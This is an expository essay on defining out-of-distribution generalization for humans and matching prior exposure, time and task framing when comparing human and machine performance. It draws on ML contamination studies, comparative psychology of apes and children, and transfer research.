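# Defining out-of-distribution for humans: matching experience, time and task when comparing human and machine generalization

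## What out-of-distribution means, and why a human life does not fit the definition

A machine-learning model is a program that adjusts itself to a set of examples and is then used on new cases. Generalization means applying what was learned from past examples to new ones. New cases are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different source than the examples did. Models often do much worse on OOD cases, while people seem to manage, so OOD tests have become a popular way to compare the two. We can look up what a model learned from if its developer kept the files, but a person learned from a whole life, and it is not obvious what would count as a different source from that.

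### The definition

Let P be the distribution that the training examples come from, and Q the distribution that the test examples come from. Each is a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is an input such as a picture and y is the right answer. The training set is a finite sample from P. A test is in-distribution when Q = P and out-of-distribution when Q ≠ P. Arjovsky (2019) makes the same distinction in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, calling a problem in-distribution if the process behind the test data is indistinguishable from the process behind the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. The items in an in-distribution test are still new to the model, but they come from the same process as the training examples.

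In Arjovsky's language example, a program learns to translate English into French from United Nations documents. Testing it on more UN documents is in-distribution, while testing it on requests typed in by ordinary users is OOD, because these have more colloquial constructions and longer or shorter sentences. In the image example, a thought experiment, a classifier learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training images stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so it can get nearly everything right by using the background, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. This is an example of brittleness, a large loss of performance when a task differs from the tasks the system usually handles.

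The distinction between in-distribution and OOD tests matters because the main mathematical theories of generalization assume that training and test data come from the same source. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) point this out in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, and add that no guarantees exist for OOD data in general. A guarantee for OOD data therefore requires an assumption about how the test distribution Q relates to the training distribution P.

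The definition is also cruder than its usual use suggests, because it only classifies a test as OOD or not, and doesn't measure how far the test distribution is from the training distribution. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in training and 90% in the test, then Q ≠ P, although every test picture resembles some training picture. Read literally, the definition makes nearly every real-world test OOD. It also applies to distributions, not single items, so calling one item OOD requires a further criterion. For example, *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests counting an item as OOD if its probability under the training distribution falls below a threshold, which somebody has to choose.

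### Different in which respect?

Whether Q differs from P depends on how one describes the data. Let φ be a description, a rule that keeps some features of an input and drops the rest. If φ keeps the animal's outline, the cow on the beach looks like thousands of training pictures, but if φ keeps the background, the same picture looks like none of the training cows and somewhat like the camels. So P and Q can differ while the described inputs, φ(x), have the same distribution under both. To claim that a test is OOD, one must therefore specify φ. This is a bigger problem for comparisons with people than for ordinary machine learning, because people and models may rely on different features.

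In materials science, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) built over 700 tests that were OOD by a chemist's description (*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*). They removed a group from the training data, such as every material containing a given element or every crystal with a given symmetry, and tested on that group. Most of the tests turned out to be easy. On one database, a neural network called ALIGNN predicted the energy of formation with an R² above 0.95 (1 is perfect) for 85% of the left-out elements. In most tests, the left-out materials lay in regions that the training data covered well, while in the tests where models did badly, the materials mostly lay outside those regions. Removing a group can leave very similar materials in the training data. For example, a training set without cubic crystals still contains slightly distorted ones that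 are nearly cubic. ALIGNN also receives each element as a set of attributes, such as electronegativity and place in the periodic table, so an unseen element resembles others in the training data. A language model that received the element's symbol as text did worst in most of the left-out-element tests, and Li and colleagues suspect that it lacked this information about similarity.

A dispute about image classifiers depended on the same choice. "Inside the training data" can mean inside the convex hull, the smallest convex region containing all the training points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that with more than about 100 dimensions a new point practically never falls inside the hull. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the training set would need roughly 2^(d/2)/d examples, which for d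 = 100 is about eleven trillion. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, took two of the same image collections and compressed the activity of a network's last hidden layer into a few dimensions. Four or eight were enough to preserve the network's accuracy, and in that space the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull. The two results are compatible because they concern different descriptions of the same pictures. The test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures, so by the P-and-Q definition they were in-distribution under either description. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that accuracy was more closely related to an image's distance from training examples than to whether it lay inside the hull.

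Knowing P exactly would not settle which items are odd. If points with low probability density p(x) are flagged as outliers, the result depends on how the data are described. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) considers re-describing the data with an invertible function f, which loses no information. The density becomes p(x)/|det J(x)|, where J is the matrix of derivatives of f, so it falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f squeezes them together. For example, a bell-shaped cloud of points in three dimensions has its highest density at the centre in ordinary coordinates, but when the same points are described by their distance and direction from the centre, the density there is zero. Under weak conditions, some re-description gives every point the same density, so no outliers remain. If Q differs from P, an invertible function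 cannot make them equal, but it can change which individual items look unfamiliar, and people usually argue about individual items.

### A life as a training set

Researchers can at least choose a description of a documented dataset, state it and check the result, but a person has no such dataset to describe. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) studied how people and models recognize objects in distorted pictures. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, they argue that OOD has no clear meaning for humans, because humans have no finite, controlled training distribution, and they use a scale of human difficulty instead. The definition of OOD requires a finite set of separate items from one fixed source, complete before the test starts and open to inspection.

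Human experience has no natural division into separate examples. A child who watches a dog cross a garden for a minute has had one example of a dog, or 1,800 at thirty frames a second, and nothing about the child makes either count the right one. However we divide the experience, the pieces are far from independent. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) describes infants' visual experience as "lumpy", meaning that repeated but varied views of a few particular objects dominate it. This may be an advantage. In every version of the paper's machine-learning experiments, models generalized better to new objects after training on lumpy sets than on uniform ones, though the link to how infants generalize is still missing.

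The definition also ignores the order of training examples, which engineers commonly shuffle. For a person, order matters, because what someone learns from algebra lessons depends on having learned to count first. The source of a person's experience also changes over time, since a five-year-old and the same person at forty meet different things. A person also keeps learning during a test, so the first ten items are experience for the eleventh. A model can make some use of earlier items if they stay in its prompt, but its parameters normally remain fixed throughout a test.

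People also choose part of what they see. Someone who enjoys puzzles looks for them, so each person's training distribution depends partly on that person and differs from everyone else's. The people most familiar with a puzzle may well be those with a knack for puzzles, which makes it hard for a test to separate experience from ability. Researchers can train a second model on the same data to find out whether the data or the model made the difference, but they can't do the same with people because they can't give one person another's life experience.

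Nobody kept a record of any of this, and a record would only partly help. Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021), in *How do we generalize?*, review evidence that the brain goes on reworking memories after the event. During rest and sleep, memories of particular episodes can turn into more general ones, and activity in the hippocampus, a brain region central to memory, may reorder events by a learned rule or connect events that are logically related but happened separately. Combining memories can also lead people to confuse what they inferred with what they experienced. A complete film of someone's life would show what went in, which may be rather different from what the person has to work with on the day of the test. (A model's parameters are not its dataset either, but there the dataset may survive to be checked.)

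Finally, it is unclear where the sample begins. Ilievski and colleagues attribute people's ability to learn from little data to strong common-sense expectations about the physical world and human behaviour, which come from evolution, experience or both. If evolution counts as training data, the human sample begins long before birth, but if it counts as part of the learner's design, like the architecture of a neural network, it is not part of P. Both choices are defensible, and the choice could change whether people or machines are judged to have generalized from less data.

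### Models that learn from much of the web

For a while, it was mostly clear what counted as out-of-distribution for a machine. Models learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million images, mostly photographs, and researchers tested them on sketches and paintings of the same objects. Foundation models made the distinction less clear. They serve many purposes and learn from very large and mixed collections, often a good part of the web. One of them, CLIP, learns to match images with captions, and it did remarkably well on the sketches.

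Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, examined how new the sketches were to CLIP. They found that at least 7.9% of a web collection of 200 million images, or about 16 million, were drawings, paintings or similar renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. They then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million natural images and compared it with a version trained on a random 57 million images from the web collection. On cleaned-up rendition tests, the first version got 17.8% right and the second got 39.6%. On natural images they scored about the same, at 39.7% and 37.0%. More than half of the second version's accuracy on renditions therefore depended on having seen renditions in training.

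Earlier work had seemed to show the opposite. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Comparative Vision Science* page, which summarizes both lines of research, reports that CLIP's OOD accuracy was largely independent of how similar the test images were to its training images. The disagreement is mostly about φ. The earlier study removed training images that closely resembled the test images, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, so the training data still included the style of the test images.

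The same thing happens with text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish those data. They looked for semantic duplicates, which are items worded differently from a test question that still teach how to solve it. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. These are lower bounds, since the search covered only 1% of the pretraining data. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The researchers also mixed duplicates of some questions from MuSR, a reasoning test, into additional training data at about the natural rate, 4 items in 10,000. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on MuSR questions that had no duplicates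 in the mix. Across their experiments, such gains mostly did not carry over to related tests, but the one for MuSR was a weak check because the model scored near chance on it.

These two studies were possible because the data were open, but outsiders cannot repeat them for most leading models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies and found that none adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests it reports. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* suggests that a disclosure mandate has not fixed this so far.

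Even with full disclosure of the training data, it would be unclear which P to use. Wang and colleagues consider a single pair of P and Q too coarse for foundation models, because training runs in stages with different data. The first stage uses a huge general corpus, the second uses instructions paired with good responses, and a third often uses human preferences between answers. A coding request in an odd format may be ordinary relative to the first stage's data but OOD relative to the second's. If the model then fails, it has failed to follow an instruction, though its programming knowledge may be adequate.

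Researchers can restore the clean definition by working at a smaller scale. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small language model letter by letter, only on simple machine-written stories presumed to contain no misspellings, so any typo in a test is new to it. Researchers cannot control a person's experience this way. A large model with secret training data is in some respects closer to a person than to that small model, although its corpus exists and its developer could search it.

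### What a comparison has to match

A human baseline is the score people get on a test, which researchers compare with a model's score. Suppose people get 85% on some unfamiliar puzzles and a model gets 50%. The gap does not by itself show that the model is brittle, because the puzzles may have been less new to the people, or the people may have had longer to think, or a practice round. Any of these differences could produce the gap even if the people and the model generalize equally well. This is an instance of the older distinction between competence, what a system is able to do, and performance, what it does under particular test conditions. A score always measures performance. Taylor and colleagues similarly warn that when a person answers correctly in a new situation, the answer alone does not show whether it came from general knowledge or from recalling a few specific memories.

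A comparison therefore has to match prior exposure, time and task framing. Prior exposure is everything relevant that a person or model met before the test began. For humans, it has to stand in for P, which nobody can write down. Time means how long people may work on an item and how much computation a model may use on it. Task framing covers the instructions, examples, practice, feedback and answer format around the item. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts even the scoring rule as part of the test distribution for language models, which would mean that marking the same answers by a different rule changes Q.

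## Deciding what the comparison is meant to show

Not every comparison has to match prior exposure, time and task framing. Suppose people score 85% on some unfamiliar puzzles and a model scores 60%. Someone might offer that gap as evidence for any of four claims, each of which needs different controls.

| Claim | What researchers must match | What may differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current performance: people do better than the model as both now stand | The items, the scoring and the conditions of actual use | Pasts, methods, equipment |
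| Ability: people can solve such puzzles and the model cannot | Instructions, practice, answer format and time, or a version of each that suits the side in question | Pasts |
| Learning: people get more out of the same experience | Everything an ability claim needs, plus prior exposure | Methods |
| Process: people and the model solve the puzzles in different ways | Items and testing conditions, with evidence beyond the total score | Total scores, and usually pasts |

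One of these claims can be true while another is false. A model that does worse today may still be the better learner if it has had much less relevant experience, and two systems with the same score may work quite differently inside.

### Which does better now

A company deciding whether its staff or a model should sort its invoices needs to know which makes fewer mistakes. The model may have learned from millions of invoices and the staff from a few hundred, but that doesn't affect the choice. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, counts finding alternatives to human labour as one purpose of comparing people and machines, alongside modelling the human mind and settling the moral or legal status of other agents. Matching the staff's and the model's experience would spoil the comparison for the company, because it would mean testing a model the company isn't going to use.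 Both should also have the time and tools they would have at work.

However, a user relies on a model for cases that haven't come up yet, and a test score predicts performance on those cases only as far as they resemble the test. ARC Prize, an organization that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, warns that unlimited training data let developers "buy" skill, which hides how well a system generalizes. Skill gained this way is fine for a company whose work stays the same, but it may be much less useful if the work changes. Similarly, the gains that Spiesberger and colleagues produced with reworded questions mostly did not carry over to related tests. So the company should find out how far its future invoices may differ from the model's training data, but it still doesn't need to give the model and the staff the same prior experience.

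If the company wants to know whether the model is brittle, it also needs a score on familiar items. A model that also gets 60% on those is weak but not brittle.

### Which has the ability

Claims about ability need more controls, since a system can fail for reasons mostly unrelated to what it knows. Babies drop their toys as if they don't know the toys will fall, but in puppet shows they look longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they expect it to fall. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses this example to argue that researchers should treat machines as developmental psychologists treat infants, and look for superficial constraints before they conclude that an ability is missing. Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" if it allows for such constraints. To make a comparison species-fair, researchers can give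 the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or give each side a version of the task that suits it.

For example, some image classifiers confidently assign labels such as "crossword puzzle" to patterns that look like noise to people. People wouldn't describe the patterns that way, but they can use any description, whereas the network had to pick from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose between the network's label and one or more random labels for the same images, people picked the network's label more often than chance. In another case that Firestone describes, Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several networks and looked for changes to a picture of a cat that would make the networks call it a dog. The changes that worked also made the picture look like a dog to people who saw it briefly. At least some of the apparent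 difference between human and machine vision therefore came from the test conditions.

Species-fair testing can also confirm a difference. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks, a common type of image network, to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. People and networks chose between the same two answers, Kim and colleagues ruled out poor acuity as an explanation, and even ducklings can do similar tasks. Firestone concludes that the difference is a deep one for these networks. That seems fair, though the conclusion doesn't carry over to other kinds of model.

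Species-fair testing has no natural end, because after any failure someone can propose one more accommodation, and Firestone grants that some other test might still reveal the missing ability. But each accommodation that fails to help rules out one explanation other than a missing ability. It also matters whether an accommodation changes the test or the system. In one case Firestone includes, networks had classified pictures by texture, so they labelled a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which texture didn't help, and these networks classified by shape. This is good evidence that networks of this kind can learn to use shape, but much weaker evidence that the original networks already had the ability, because the researchers had changed the training as well as the test.

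In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of ignoring causes of failure other than a lack of competence. One such cause is the wording of a test. Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and also compared the probabilities the models gave each one. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the answers did. Mismatched preparation can also hide an ability. In Lampinen's grammar study, models caught up with people once their prompts included a few examples. Too little computation can have the same effect. Millière and Rathkopf ran a model that filled a blank wrongly after a few internal steps and correctly after more.

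A dispute about analogies shows how far this defence can be taken. Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that language models matched or beat average people on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" When Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, the models' scores fell, which they took as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that solving the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which models of the time did badly without tools. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap between models and people, since counting is trivial for a person who can see the new alphabet.

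The reply may be right in this case, but unfamiliar items nearly always add some extra demand, so it could excuse almost any OOD failure. Researchers can check this explanation by testing the extra demand separately. If a model can identify which letter comes two places after K in the shuffled alphabet but still fails the analogies, counting doesn't explain the failure.

Millière and Rathkopf also discuss interference inside a model. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network formed a general method for new sums while memorized answers were still spoiling its results. Millière and Rathkopf argue that the method exists even when something suppresses its output, because researchers can isolate it inside the network. This is their answer to the objection that an ability which other processes can override is just a fragile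 ability. Their answer seems right as a point about ability, but anyone who has to rely on the network's results will care more about the fragility.

### Which learns more from the same experience

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence in terms of learning. As ARC Prize quotes the definition, a system's intelligence is how efficiently it learns new skills across a range of tasks, given its priors (what it has before it starts to learn), its experience and how much generalization the tasks demand. In Chollet's formula, roughly, each task contributes its generalization difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience. To make comparisons with people fair, Chollet built a set of puzzles that require only knowledge close to what people are born with. The series now includes ARC-AGI-3, which uses invented games.

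The argument for this definition is that skill alone doesn't show whether a system learns well or has just practised a lot. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that intelligence is only efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that this efficiency is one manifestation of it. A more practical problem for comparisons with people is that nobody knows what to put in the denominator for priors and experience. Suppose a model used 10 units of priors and experience to reach some level of skill. People would be twice as efficient as the model if they used 5 units to reach the same level, and half as efficient if they used 20.

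The same uncertainty affects the scores of 85 and 60. Let Y(s, e) be the score of system s after experience e. Researchers have measured two scores:

Y(person, human past) = 85  
Y(model, model's past) = 60

The gap can then be split like this:

25 = [85 − Y(model, human past)] + [Y(model, human past) − 60]

The first bracket is the part of the gap due to the system, since both scores in it follow a human past. The second is the part due to experience, since both scores in it belong to the model. The data can't determine the size of each part, because Y(model, human past) is the score of a model that has had a human's experience, and there is no such model to test. If it would score 60, all 25 points are due to the system. If it would score 70, the system accounts for 15 points and experience for 10, and at 85 experience accounts for all 25. It might even score 95, which would mean that the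 model learns better than people do from the same experience and scored lower only because of its past.

More data of the same kind won't show how much each cause contributes. Testing ten thousand more people and fifty more models would make the 85 and the 60 more precise, but every new person would still have a human past and every new model a model's past, so the two causes would remain confounded.

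A second level of exposure on at least one side would help. If researchers train the model on similar puzzles until it has had as much relevant experience as the people, and it then scores 75, experience accounts for 15 points of the gap and the system for the remaining 10. This only works if the model's new level of experience equals the human one. The researchers might instead add the equivalent of 50 hours of practice, see the score rise from 60 to 68, and assume that it would keep rising at that rate. If people have had the equivalent of 100 extra hours, the model would reach 76 with the same practice and people would still lead by 9 points. If people have had 200, the model would reach 92 and lead by 7. So even with a second level, the researchers need some estimate of how much experience the people have had.

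### When system and experience interact

There is a further problem even when the levels match exactly. Suppose the researchers also find people with as little relevant exposure as the original model, and these people score 80. All four scores are now available:

| | Little exposure | Much exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 80 | 85 |
| Model | 60 | 75 |

When both have had much exposure, people lead the model by 10 points, so 10 points of the original 25-point gap are due to the system and 15 to experience. When both have had little exposure, people lead by 20, so 20 points are due to the system and 5 to experience. Both splits are correct. They differ because exposure helps the model more than it helps people, which statisticians call an interaction, so the system has no single share of the gap. The researchers needed all four scores to detect this interaction.

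An interaction can also reverse the ranking. If the people with little exposure had scored 55, the model would lead by 5 points with little exposure and trail by 10 with much. Any claim about which side handles unfamiliar puzzles better would then have to specify how much exposure both sides had. For someone who wants to know which side learns more from additional experience, the interaction is the main result, because the people in this example gained 30 points from the extra exposure and the model gained 15.

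Whether people or the model benefit more from exposure can depend on the scale. If exposure takes people from 74 to 85 percent correct and the model from 60 to 75, the model seems to benefit more, gaining 15 points to people's 11. But the odds of a right answer roughly double for both. Researchers should therefore decide how to measure a gain before they see the scores, particularly if one side is near the ceiling.

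### The precedent of apes and children

Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, have argued about the same problem for years. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, examined nine studies that had reported that human children understand others better than apes do. In all nine, the children and apes also differed in testing environment, preparation, sampling and procedure, and in eight they differed in age. One study compared one-year-old children with apes whose average age was 19. The children had grown up among people who point at things, while most of the apes had lived in institutions with little pointing.

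Some of the differences in procedure were large. In a study by van der Goot and colleagues, children sat less than two metres from toys they couldn't reach, and about half pointed from where they were. The apes were six metres from their food, and none of the ten gestured before moving closer. When Leavens and colleagues tested 166 chimpanzees at distances like the children's, about half communicated from where they were.

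Apes with a human upbringing provide the second level of exposure. Two of the eight apes in a study by Tomasello and colleagues, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, had grown up in human surroundings. On average the apes did worse than the children at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects, but these two did about as well. Two animals are a small sample, and upbringing was not randomly assigned, but other evidence also suggests that exposure to humans matters. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* reports that apes did not reliably follow human pointing without extensive, intense experience with humans, and also questions why an ape should care about a human gesture at all. Upbringing matters within a species too. According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, chimpanzees with an impoverished first two years did worse on a test of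 flexible learning than chimpanzees raised by their mothers, although all had lived at the same facility for the previous six years.

Researchers who see a real species difference answer that children do these things spontaneously, while apes need training. Leavens and colleagues reply that "spontaneous" usually means that nobody knows how the child came to do it. Children take about nine months to follow a pointing gesture to something nearby, and almost twice as long to follow one to something behind them, so an ape can't be fairly tested after a few afternoons of exposure. The same reply applies to the claim that people solve a new puzzle without any training.

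A confounded comparison leaves the cause of a difference open, but it doesn't show that apes and children are alike, and some differences remain once the confound is removed. Apes raised in human homes, where they heard about as much speech as children do, still did not learn to speak, and Leavens and colleagues accept this as a true species difference. But Firestone notes that chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so even matched experience doesn't settle whether they lack the underlying ability. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who lived with a human family. Nim learned some words and short phrases, but far fewer words than children with similar experience, and did not acquire the grammar. To claim that apes learn language less well than children from the same experience, researchers need to match experience by raising the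 ape in a home and also remove an obstacle to performance by teaching it signs.

Whether two species can have the same upbringing is also debatable. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* reports little evidence that adult apes teach their young, and suggests that human infants learn to pick up more from communicative signals than other animals do. A child and an ape raised in one household may therefore get quite different experience from it. If so, part of the experience depends on the learner. The same could be true of a person and a model given identical data, since the person would choose what to attend to.

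### Do people really learn from so little?

Claims about learning usually favour people because people seem to need so few examples. Buckner suspects that this impression comes from "anthropofabulation", the bias of judging non-humans against an inflated picture of human performance. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* recounts a similar complaint from the primatologist Christophe Boesch, who objected that researchers demanded proof that apes acquire their cultural differences by imitation or teaching but took this for granted in humans.

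As with the child who watched a dog, it is unclear how many examples an infant gets from ten minutes with a new toy. Buckner thinks tens of thousands might be a fairer count than one, since the infant sees the toy from many angles and its brain may later replay the memory many times. Similarly, adults who can copy an unfamiliar handwritten character after seeing it once have spent years reading and writing other characters. Buckner argues that critics cannot fairly fault a model for its large training set until someone knows how much practice such quick learning depends on.

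This is a good argument against counting the toy once, but it doesn't establish the larger number. At the ten to twelve images per second that Buckner gives as a rough frame rate for human vision, ten minutes come to about 6,000 to 7,000 views, so the rest must come from replay or a finer way of counting. Replay adds no new observations, and researchers who count it for people should also count each of a model's passes over the same data. Even a generous count won't close every gap. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, played over 100 million games against itself, while Buckner estimates that Lee Sedol, the champion it faced, could not have played more than 50,000. Each of Lee's games would have to count at least 2,000 times to make the totals equal.

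Researchers can correct part of the bias by measuring human performance instead of imagining it. If the 85% comes from real people, it isn't an exaggeration, although those people may have had better conditions than the model. Buckner's argument also expressly leaves open whether what networks learn transfers to radically different tasks, a limitation that matters for OOD tests.

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein give experience an even larger role in their idea of "direct fit". On this view, a brain adjusts a huge number of parameters to very dense experience, much as a large neural network does, and handles new cases by interpolating between old ones, without first extracting simple rules. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* offers some support. It compares networks with chicks raised in controlled surroundings and finds that direct fit is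 a viable strategy for learning to see. If human thinking in general works like this, people may do well on supposedly unfamiliar puzzles because they have already experienced so many similar cases, and much of the 25-point gap could be due to experience.

But a viable strategy isn't necessarily the one that brains use, and learning to see is quite different from solving abstract puzzles. The idea may also explain too much. Whether a new case lies between old ones depends on how one describes the cases, as the dispute about convex hulls showed, so after any human success someone could choose a description that makes it interpolation. Supporters could make the idea testable by choosing the description first and predicting which items people will fail.

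### Whether both work in the same way

Total scores are weak evidence about process, because different processes can produce the same answers. Leavens and colleagues, writing about children, point out that if rain makes Sue wet, finding Sue wet doesn't prove that it rained. Similarly, a child who asks for food from the adult who can see the child may understand what seeing is, or may have learned which adults respond. Claims about process need other evidence, such as which items humans and models get wrong and how their answers change when researchers alter the items.

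Even this evidence can mislead if the test items were selected by testing only people or only networks. People can recognize an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph that shows the cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy drops sharply when the patch is slightly smaller. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, and Ullman and colleagues concluded that people rely on discrete features and networks do not. However, they had found those patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues found patches by testing a network instead, networks' accuracy dropped just as sharply.

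Firestone treats this as a similarity in process and considers it less significant that people and networks need different patches. For a study of brittleness, that difference may matter more than the similarity. A classifier that relies on different features from people will fail when those features change, however similar the rest of its processing is. So anyone who claims that people and models work in the same way should specify whether they mean the features used, the steps taken, or only the pattern of errors.

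A difference in process also doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf call that inference "mechanistic chauvinism". If a model has learned a general method for addition, it can add, even if people use another method. Unlike Buckner's anthropofabulation, this bias concerns how a system works and doesn't require an exaggerated view of human performance. Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human thought is the natural yardstick, since it is the only undisputed example of thinking with language and the models learn from human text. They accept human thought as a starting point for investigation, but not as a set of conditions a model must meet.

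They are right that the method need not be human, but it does need to be general, and a test on familiar items may not reveal whether it is. A program that had memorized every sum up to 100 would match a program with a general rule until someone tested a larger sum. If a model is known to use a different method from humans, that is a good reason to test it on items where the two methods would give different answers. Researchers can also look inside a model, which may help them tell whether it lacks a method or has one that something else suppresses. But Millière and Rathkopf caution that researchers can sometimes decode a feature or circuit that contributes little to what the network does.

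## Measuring how unfamiliar a test is to people

Anyone who claims that people cope better than a model with unfamiliar tasks needs to know how unfamiliar those tasks were to the people. Researchers have no full record of what a person has experienced, so they use substitutes. They can estimate how much a test differs from things people have probably seen before, create items that nobody has seen, or measure how much people's performance drops and treat a larger drop as a sign of a more unfamiliar test. A test can be very unfamiliar by one of these measures and quite ordinary by another.

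### Distance from past experience

Psychologists have studied generalization, which they call transfer, for over a century. In near transfer the old and new problems look alike, while in far transfer they share a structure but look different. *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization* (Dekker, Otto and Summerfield, 2022) reports that people often manage near transfer and frequently fail at far transfer. In one of the oldest experiments, Woodworth and Thorndike trained people at length to judge the area of rectangles, but they got no better at judging the area of other shapes. Later studies had people read how an army captured a fortress, then asked them how to destroy a tumour with X-rays, a problem with an analogous solution. The story sometimes helps, but it is hard to rule out that the researcher gave the solution away with a hint.

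Psychologists have long disagreed about whether far transfer happens much. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), Barnett and Ceci argued that the dispute had made little progress because researchers had not specified what "far" meant. They list nine dimensions along which an old and a new situation can differ. Three concern what people transfer: the kind of skill, the kind of performance change that researchers measure, and the demands on memory. The other six concern the context: the field of knowledge, the physical setting, the time that has passed, the purpose, the social setting and the modality (for example, speech or writing). A student who learns a rule about averages in class and uses it in an exam the next day faces a small change in one or two of these dimensions. If the same student uses the rule a year later to judge a shop's special offer, nearly all the context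 has changed. Barnett and Ceci conclude that researchers should not look for a single effect size for far transfer. There is substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but researchers have not tested some of the critical ones.

A test therefore has several distances from past experience rather than one, and these may differ between a person and a model. A new room or a year's delay can matter a lot to a person but matters little to a model whose parameters stay fixed. The taxonomy also has no units, so we can't use it to tell whether a year's delay is a greater distance than a change of subject.

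Shepard's law does supply a number. As Wu, Meder and Schulz (2024), in *Unifying Principles of Generalization*, explain it, Roger Shepard placed stimuli as points in a "psychological space". Researchers work out the positions from people's confusions: the more often people respond to one stimulus as if it were another, the closer together the two points go. The probability that people extend a response from a known stimulus x to a new one x′ then falls exponentially with the distance d between them:

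g(x, x′) = e^(−d/λ)

The constant λ sets how quickly generalization fades. With λ = 1, the probability is about 37% at a distance of 1, 14% at 2 and 5% at 3.

The exponential form can be explained by uncertainty about how widely a property applies. Suppose someone eats one bitter berry. Bitter berries fill some region of the space, which Shepard called a consequential region, but the person doesn't know how large it is. Along a single dimension, suppose the region has length s and all its possible positions around the first berry are equally likely. If s is larger than d, the region also contains a berry at distance d from the first with probability 1 − d/s. The person doesn't know s, so they have to average over all possible lengths. If the probability of a length s is proportional to s·e^(−s/λ), the average is exactly e^(−d/λ). Other assumptions about the lengths give somewhat different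 curves that also fall with distance.

The law seems to hold even when people haven't been taught which response to give. In *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization*, Alvarez had people make up names for novel objects, and the probability that two objects got the same name declined exponentially with their dissimilarity.

Whether a test is OOD depends on how one describes the data, and an advantage of Shepard's method is that people's confusions are evidence of the description they themselves use. But the law concerns generalization from one known stimulus to one new one. The researcher supplies the known stimulus in a laboratory, but outside it nobody knows which of a person's millions of experiences is closest to the test item. Wu and colleagues also report a well-known objection that one can define the similarity of any two things in endless ways. Modern theories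 address this by modelling how people select the features that matter in a given context. As with the idea of direct fit, researchers have to choose the measure before they see the results.

### Novelty by construction

Researchers don't have to search for the nearest experience if they invent the task. In the experiments by Dekker and colleagues, 25 cues, made by combining five shapes with five colours, each stood for a location on a screen. In one version, the colour determined the column and the shape determined the row, or the reverse. In each round, participants got feedback on nine cues and then had to choose the locations of the other sixteen without feedback. The researchers had made up the rule, so nobody could have learned it earlier, and they knew exactly which cues each person and each neural network had practised on.

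When the nine practice cues made up one full row and one full column, 47 of 64 people generalized to the remaining cues, and none of 63 standard networks did. When the practice cues lay on the two diagonals instead, 21 of 61 people and 24 of 61 networks generalized, although people still had a higher average test score. These counts exclude the 69 of 304 volunteers who hadn't learned the practice cues well enough. Both conditions had the same number of practice cues and new cues, so the choice of practice cues alone cut the share of people who generalized from 73% to 34%. Tests that all use "new combinations of known features" can therefore differ in how unfamiliar they are to people, and a claim based on only one of these conditions would have been misleading.

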